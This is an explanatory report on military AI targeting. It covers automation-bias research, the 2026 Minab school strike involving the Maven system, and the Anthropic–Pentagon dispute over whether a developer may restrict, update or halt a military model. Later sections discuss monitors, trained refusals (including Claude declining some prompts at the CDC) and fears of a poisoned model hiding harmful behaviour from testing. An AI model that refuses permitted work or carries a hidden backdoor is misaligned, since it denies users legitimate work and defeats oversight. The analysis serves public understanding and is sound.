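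In the largest study discussed here, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

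After most answers, participants received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Overall, participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

People with a moderate background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to switch after advice from an AI. Their chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

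Performance in practice also seemed to matter. People who got every practice aircraft right followed AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Harder rounds, such as those with a hidden tail fin, made switching about 3.5 percentage points more likely. That effect is modest, but analysts in a war face much harder conditions.

Switching is sometimes the right choice, as when a participant drops a wrong answer after correct advice. Among people who did poorly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of its advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, very few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. The study also compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course in AI would make an analyst more careful.

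The results are even harder to apply to war, because the participants were members of the public, their mistakes could not kill anyone, and no commander was demanding more targets. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because junior personnel do such identification work, but they also recommend studying people directly involved in national security. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Lavender's reviewers reportedly started with a name the machine had already marked. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly a machine's suggestion influences someone who has not yet formed an opinion.

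Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people learn more about AI, but the kind of experience they have might matter. The officers reported checking Lavender's choices carefully at first, then stopping because it was usually right. Long periods without error had similarly made Patriot crews less vigilant. Analysts probably need to see a machine's failures as well as its successes. Kahn and her colleagues recommend combining training, design and organisational procedures.

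One such procedure is friction, a deliberate obstacle to quick approval. For example, an analyst could be required to write down his own judgement before seeing the score, as participants in the experiment did. They kept their first answer about 77% of the time, but there was no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unknown how much the order helped.

B. said that after the first week of the war, the army cut the number of civilians it permitted to be killed for each junior militant from 15 to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home. If his account is accurate, a crude fixed limit stopped strikes that a 20-second review would have let through. He said the army then raised the limit again.

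## The Minab school strike and US targeting doctrine, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign Operation Epic Fury, a US strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on a US target list because analysts had classified the site years earlier as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and nobody had corrected the entry. In Gaza, by contrast, officers described a program that put people on target lists because their data resembled a militant's.

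No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or that a software fault caused the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have said anonymously that some staff relied too much on an AI-enabled targeting system. News coverage up to early December mentions no published report of that investigation, so the explanation still rests largely on anonymous accounts.

### The strike and the death toll

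The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) pieces together the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools in Iran were closing. Five parents were among those killed in the strike on the school, which the provincial governor, quoted by Amnesty International, said happened at 10:45.

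Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Associated Press could not verify the number. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions consultant who examined images for Reuters thought the explosions in the compound were simultaneous or nearly so (Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Forty minutes might have been enough to call off a second strike, and newer Tomahawks can be retargeted in flight. But the teachers, who knew most about the school that morning, or someone else who knew about it would have had to reach someone who controlled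 the missiles.

Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, made the most careful count of the dead. It identified 157 victims, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Other figures range from at least 155 to 182. The lowest comes from *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, a report by the pro-Hezbollah outlet Al-Ahed News. The highest is the sum of the 168 children and 14 adults in an Iranian state media count cited in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. State media had earlier given 168 as the total, so some later statements have probably applied that figure to the children alone.

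### From target file to approved strike

Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains that the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of targets that the United States compiled over decades, and the base was probably on it. Deliberate targets go through several checks before a strike.

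| Step | What staff check | What could have exposed the error at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What the site is, what it does for the enemy and exactly where it stands | A recent satellite image, or the school's own website |
| Vetting | Whether the intelligence supports that description | The date of the last review, or a note that an analyst made in 2019 |
| Validation | Whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement | A lawyer's question about the age of the evidence |
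| No-strike list | Whether the site has protection, as hospitals and schools do | An up-to-date entry for the school |
| Collateral damage estimation | How many civilians the weapon might harm, and whether another weapon, angle or hour would spare them | A survey of who used the buildings in the compound |
| Approval | Whether the commander accepts the remaining risk | A database warning about old intelligence |
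| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Whether anything has changed | A comparison of old and new images |

Several of the seven checks start from the same file, so they can all miss the same mistake. If the file describes a building as part of a naval base, a lawyer who reads it sees a lawful target. The collateral damage estimate is especially unlikely to catch this kind of error, because planners use it mainly to work out the harm around a target. They have no reason to count the people inside as civilians if they believe the building is military. Only a check that uses information from outside the file can expose a wrong description.

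### Why nobody corrected the record

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Commercial satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to Just Security, the block also contained buildings that the Guard's navy still used, which were lawful targets. Planners therefore had good reason to attack the compound, but not the school.

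NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the pitch visible in the 2018 picture. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, which would be a fault in the data, or it may have shown the changes without anyone recognising them, which would be a fault in how people read it.

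Officials told Bloomberg that at least one analyst detected changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. This was almost seven years before the strike, far more time than anyone had on the Vincennes or at Kunduz, but the analyst had no working way to reach the people who could remove the target.

Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

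The most damaging claim, from Cohen's sources, is that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" and approved the strikes. If this is true, the people with the authority to halt the attack knew the record was out of date. The warning would not have told them that the building was a school, but it would have given them a reason to check again, and they could have delayed the strike without losing a fixed target.

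The Pentagon launched a programme to prevent civilian harm in 2022, with real-time mapping of where civilians were, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut several teams doing this work by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials blamed its absence partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning.

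If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per target to compare a recent image with an old one and search the web, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Ten people would finish in just over three working days, while one person would need 31. If the old team had received the list a week before the war, it could have given every target this quick check, but a team of one could not have.

### Maven, Claude and the tempo of the campaign

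The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, in one program for planning and commanding operations. Staff can use it to choose a target, match it with a weapon and send the plan for approval. Albergotti compares using it to ordering a takeaway from an app that suggests dishes.

Language models have a smaller part in targeting. Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to scan and summarise documents. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. No published account connects Claude with the entry for the Minab school.

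Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026)). In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and people involved in the investigation said Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that people still made the final decisions about what to attack and when (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026)).

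US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and they made the Guard's navy a high priority. They entered the Minab site into Maven with the old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

The planners created the time pressure themselves. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing pre-planned strikes is different from rushing in active combat, especially when the attacker chooses when to begin. Planners could have held back one building for a short check and still attacked the rest of the compound on time, although surprise has military value and a ship that escapes on the first day may fire on the second. According to Bloomberg, all the pressure was to strike as much as possible at once, so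 the error to avoid was leaving a target unstruck.

### Stale data, human error or software error

Stale data is the best-supported explanation for the strike, since several groups of officials have given it to different journalists and it fits the satellite images. Earlier accounts were less clear. In March, one person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong place. Later accounts have mostly displaced these versions, but a stale record explains only how the school got onto the target list, not why it stayed there.

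Human error accounts for much of the mistake that led to the Minab school strike. An analyst's note did not reach the main database, commanders reportedly dismissed warnings, and nobody ran a routine check. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would probably have avoided it, since a simple internet search turned up the school.

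Nobody has publicly reported that Maven attached the wrong coordinates to the site, dropped a warning when it imported the record, or ranked the building highly because of a false inference, any of which would be a software error. Ranking a supposed naval facility as a priority would not be one, because the planners wanted the program to do that. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

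The over-reliance that officials complained about falls between human and software error. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it is unclear why. This resembles automation bias, except that these staff may have trusted the program to perform a check that was not one of its functions. Albergotti's contrast between humans and AI is too simple if people skipped a check because they thought the AI had made it. But NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain", overstates the AI's role, because the same wrong entry could have led to the same strike in a slower campaign with paper files.

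Investigators could narrow down the cause by recovering what the approving officers saw. If Maven displayed the age of the imagery and the database warning next to the target, the officers ignored them. If Maven left them out, it worked as built but its design contributed to the error, much as the missing altitude on the Vincennes's large screens contributed to that ship's error.

### The unpublished investigation

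Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment also indicated US responsibility, according to Cohen. On 13 March Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The general submitted the findings in April. Central Command, which commissioned the investigation and approved the strikes, has held the findings since.

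Cohen's sources said leaders never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. They suspected leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment, because a similar review in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. That could justify a delay in assigning blame, but it is a weaker reason for another restriction the sources alleged, which limited the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. An April ceasefire ended the main campaign, but US aircraft struck an Iranian missile site as late as 17 November, according to The Vanguard USA's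 *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026).

Lawmakers have pressed for the report without success. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the findings (ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026)). Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Adam Smith, who expects to lead the House Armed Services Committee from January, has promised oversight of the war (The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026)).

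The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump first blamed Iran, and in July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was "possible" but doubted that anyone would ever establish what happened. The military moved faster in past cases. It took less than a month to admit that a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had killed ten civilians. Within seven months of the Kunduz strike, it had published its investigation and disciplined 16 people, while no discipline has been reported in coverage of Minab.

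Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", which matters because ordinary carelessness is not enough for a war crime. The reported decision to bypass database warnings would be strong evidence of recklessness if investigators confirmed it and showed that the commanders understood the risk.

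The findings are not binding, and in mid-November legal scholars were still working from "the available evidence" (Amann and Dannenbaum, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, 2026). Also in November, an Iranian vice president said that Tehran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Such cases would probably face the same immunity that stopped lawsuits by the families of Flight 655 victims.

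The Army has meanwhile briefed families on its inquiry into an attack from the same weekend, when an undetected Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, also unpublished, which concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent the deaths. Several of the relatives briefed were unhappy with that conclusion.

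### Human approval and automated cross-checks

On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, and critics warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports the witnesses' doubt because people approved an attack on a school, even though Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision may well be accurate.

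Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that connecting more systems and adding more AI could prevent such errors. For example, software could automatically check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Palantir has since added a similar check to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, it re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify the target, and has already caught some anomalies.

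The two views are compatible, and a rough calculation suggests how. Suppose that one military site in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year. A list of 1,000 targets whose records are all seven years old then contains about seven civilian sites. Let an automatic check flag 90% of these, along with 5% of the genuine targets. It will raise about 56 flags, six of them correct, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each will finish in 14 hours instead of the 250 needed to review every target by hand. Less than one civilian site, on average, will get through unflagged. (The rates are assumptions.)

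However, only about one flag in nine is right, so a busy officer will soon find most flags a nuisance. A flagged building still has about an 89% probability of being military, but that is below the 95% threshold in the earlier example of a planned strike. The sensible default is to hold a flagged target until somebody has checked it. If commanders can dismiss flags in bulk because a war is about to start, the check achieves very little, and Cohen's sources describe something similar happening with the old warnings.

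An enemy could also abuse the check by labelling its bases as schools on public maps. This is a good reason to have a person review each flag instead of letting software delete the target. Reviewers would have to avoid assuming that an unflagged target is safe to strike, since some of Central Command's staff reportedly made roughly that mistake about Maven.

### The targeting publication of April 2026

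In April, while the investigator was submitting his findings, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine. The new edition is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition in a June report that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines to address them, but does not provide any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects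 and timing of attacks and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future, while the reply describes present practice. But the reply leaves open which decisions are "critical". Placing a building on a list of first-day targets might not count, although it was one of the decisions that mattered most at Minab.

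When a person monitors attacks instead of initiating them, each attack goes ahead unless that person stops it, as when a Patriot battery is switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a single officer monitoring every attack would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. The need for speed may justify this arrangement for missile defence, but hardly for striking a building that had stood in the same place for years.

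The publication also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff called a key update. A spokesperson attributed the revisions to a multiyear process, so they were probably not a response to Minab. It is unclear who will carry out the new guidance after the staff cuts.

One passage suggests that AI could corroborate data by quickly comparing it across several platforms. This would have helped at Minab if one of the platforms had held the analyst's 2019 note or a recent photograph, but not if they had all copied the same old classification.

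### A network of AI agents

On the day Bloomberg published its report, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that can exchange results. He said the network would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

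Whether this becomes an autonomous decision chain depends on how often a person has to make a decision between one agent and the next, which the published statement does not specify. Directive 3000.09 would probably not cover agents that only prepare targets.

If such a network had handled the Minab file, one agent might have retrieved the record, another ranked the site, a third matched it with a missile and a fourth summarised the legal position. The officer at the end would have seen four consistent results, all derived from one outdated entry. Designers could reduce this danger by making every agent pass on the date and origin of its evidence, and making the network stop when that evidence is older than a set limit. A named person would have to renew the evidence before the network could continue. With a one-year limit, the network would have stopped the Minab file because its imagery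 was from 2019.

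## Whether the developer may stop a military AI system

The company that builds an AI model may discover a fault in it before any soldier does, which is a reason to give the company some power to halt the model's use. The US government rejected that idea in 2026. After Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, the department barred the company from its contracts. In June, President Trump ordered that no supplier should be able to disable the military's AI without government approval.

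### The dispute, January to March 2026

Judge Rita Lin set out the history, mostly from undisputed evidence, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

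That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum telling officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance partly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

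At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

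The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore less about what the military would do with Claude in 2026 than about who could change that later. On 26 February, Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

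More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred all military contractors from any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no legal basis. The Iran campaign began the next day, and the military used Claude in it.

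On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The analysis behind the decision was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and might disable or alter Claude during operations. Two days after finishing the memo, he told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

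### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., each concerning a different law. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law in that case, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

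The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the government on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court found that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's responsibility.

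The two courts applied different laws and also viewed the same technology differently. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the D.C. Circuit still found enough risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin gave more weight to the department's control over updates, because the department tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

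Every AI developer trains its own models, so the D.C. Circuit's technical reasoning could apply to almost any developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, which leaves trust as the remaining difference. At the May hearing, two of the three judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in its supplier were sufficient grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

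### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had interpreted a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor, according to a Reuters report relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. News coverage up to 3 December mentions no decision. The second designation therefore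 still stands, and contractors who use Claude in government work face legal risk despite Anthropic's victory in California.

It is unclear how much the military still uses Claude. In March the department told its staff to remove it from all systems within 180 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, nor for supply chain work or anything Anthropic refuses to do. His answer leaves open other uses, which he did not describe.

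Michael also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes only two remaining restrictions on military use, and neither is that broad. He may have been thinking of the stricter terms for ordinary customers, or counting much of battlefield management as autonomous warfare.

### Four powers a developer might hold

Hegseth's phrase "veto power" covers several different things, and Anthropic held only some of them.

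| Power | How it works | What Anthropic had | Role in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual limit | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | Two prohibitions, with no technical means to enforce them | The main disagreement |
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | Some influence, through training before delivery | Officials cited past refusals and feared hidden changes in future models |
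| Withholding updates | The developer keeps back a new model or a correction | The ability to stop supplying new models | Feared, but the government's lawyers concentrated on harmful updates |
| Remote shutdown | The developer disables a model already in use | None | Feared, until the government dropped the claim |

The contractual limit worked only if the department kept to it, and Anthropic might never have learned of a breach because it could not see what military users asked Claude. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, had expected the department to call them in real time to request an exception. Such a call would be useless to a ship's crew with 83 seconds before a missile arrives. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limit, so a commander in an emergency could have used Claude first and argued about the contract afterwards.

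The best-documented refusals occurred at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. The military version had a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

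In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only model updates, not a shutdown. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or switch off an installed model. Engineers also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, because they have to train a new model and replace the old one.

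The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might "poison" a new model by hiding a harmful behaviour in it. Testing does not completely rule this out. A behaviour that appears in one prompt in 100,000 has a 97% chance of going undetected in 3,000 random tests. But an accidental flaw that rare would be just as hard to detect in any company's model, and Lin found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would plant a harmful behaviour.

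### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract language it published allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes. It prohibits using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement, this clause adds little to the existing rules.

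OpenAI kept some technical influence. It said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI may be better able to block a request than Anthropic was on military systems. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just won a deal with a customer Anthropic had lost, but his criticism fits the contract clause fairly well.

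Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February. The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement states that its models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. On these accounts, all three companies accepted the department's main condition, while OpenAI and Google kept wording that resembles Anthropic's limits but restricts much less.

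### The June memorandum

The January memorandum dealt with what contracts permit. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June order that required a new weapons directive, also covers what suppliers are technically able to do. It requires that no commercial entity be able to prevent the use of a national security AI system, disable it or materially change it without government approval. It also requires systems to be steerable and controllable, and allows the government to end contracts.

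These clauses clearly exclude a remote shutdown controlled by the supplier and any significant update that the government has not approved. They probably also exclude a model trained to refuse lawful requests, because the refusals prevent some uses and make the model harder to steer. OpenAI's safety software might need approval for the same reason. Withholding an update is the least clear case, because a company that declines to deliver its next model has not disabled or changed the current one. The government can end the contract, but it still would not get the update.

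The memorandum places the right to halt a system inside the chain of command. Commanders have the authority to stop using a system, and the controllability requirement is meant to give them the means. A supplier may still decline to sign a contract, but that does not stop an attack already under way. Some of the relevant information remains outside the chain of command, however, because the people who know most about how a model fails often work for the company that trained it.

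### A defect found during a war

Suppose that during a war the military uses a model to summarise 1,000 intelligence files a day. The developer discovers that the model sometimes leaves out the date of the evidence, as could matter a great deal with a file like the one on the Minab school. The fault occurs only in long files, which make up a tenth of the total, and affects a fifth of those. The model therefore produces 20 faulty summaries a day. (The numbers are assumptions.)

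The government's argument from democratic authority is strong on the question of who should decide what to do next. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in a brief in the D.C. case that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the president and the public. A developer with a remote switch would have to stop 980 sound summaries to prevent 20 bad ones, without knowing which operations depended on them. An officer who can see the operations is better placed to make that choice, and Congress and the courts can question the officer afterwards.

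But this argument concerns who may act on the defect, and gives no reason to keep the developer from reporting it. It is also less persuasive against limits based on reliability. A manufacturer that sets a maximum temperature for an engine is describing what the engine can do, and few people would accuse it of taking military decisions away from the air force. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was largely based on reliability. Its limit on surveillance depended more on a political judgement, which elected officials have a better claim to make.

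America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology puts troops at risk in the middle of an operation, even if it plans no sabotage. Suddenly shutting down faulty software that guides interceptors against incoming missiles could kill the people it was meant to protect, while pausing software that writes intelligence summaries would usually only delay work. A supplier can also fail troops by leaving a fault in place. If a corrected model takes ten days to train and test, the old one will produce another 200 faulty summaries in the meantime.

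Anthropic's best argument is that it knows the model. Amodei told the department in January that the company's proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In the example, the developer's warning would let staff keep using the model for short files and read only the 100 long ones themselves, instead of checking all 1,000. But the developer cannot tell which summaries have already contributed to a target list. Its knowledge therefore supports a duty to warn more strongly than a power to stop the system.

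The absence of settled rules is another reason for a contractual limit. "Any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the department can change its own weapons policy while UN members spend two more years discussing an instrument. A limit set by the company at least gives the company and the department a definite rule before a war begins. But the company can also revise its limit, and voters cannot remove its directors, so Congress would be a better source of lasting limits. Anthropic's restrictions would not have helped with this defect, because they allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis.

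The developer should therefore have to warn an office that knows where the military uses the model and can reach every unit concerned. That office should be able to suspend the affected function at once, while commanders decide whether an urgent operation justifies an exception. The contract could name the office, set a deadline for its reply and require a named officer to accept the risk in writing if use continues. After a serious warning, the default for target summaries should be to pause. For missile defence, the default may have to be continued use under closer supervision. A telephone number alone is not enough, because at Kunduz a warning reached a headquarters 18 minutes before the gunship fired its last round.

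The clauses of the June memorandum described above settle who may change or disable a system, but they do not create a way for suppliers to give warnings. The dispute may also have made suppliers less willing to give them. Michael's memo cited, as one reason for distrusting Anthropic, that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, this referred to one executive's comment to a software vendor. Anthropic took no known step to stop the operation, and Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to it.

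The test for manufacturers' immunity encourages suppliers to warn the government of dangers, whereas Michael's reasoning gives them a motive to keep quiet. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions". But the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld is still in force, and a company that finds a fault during a future war may hesitate to report it.
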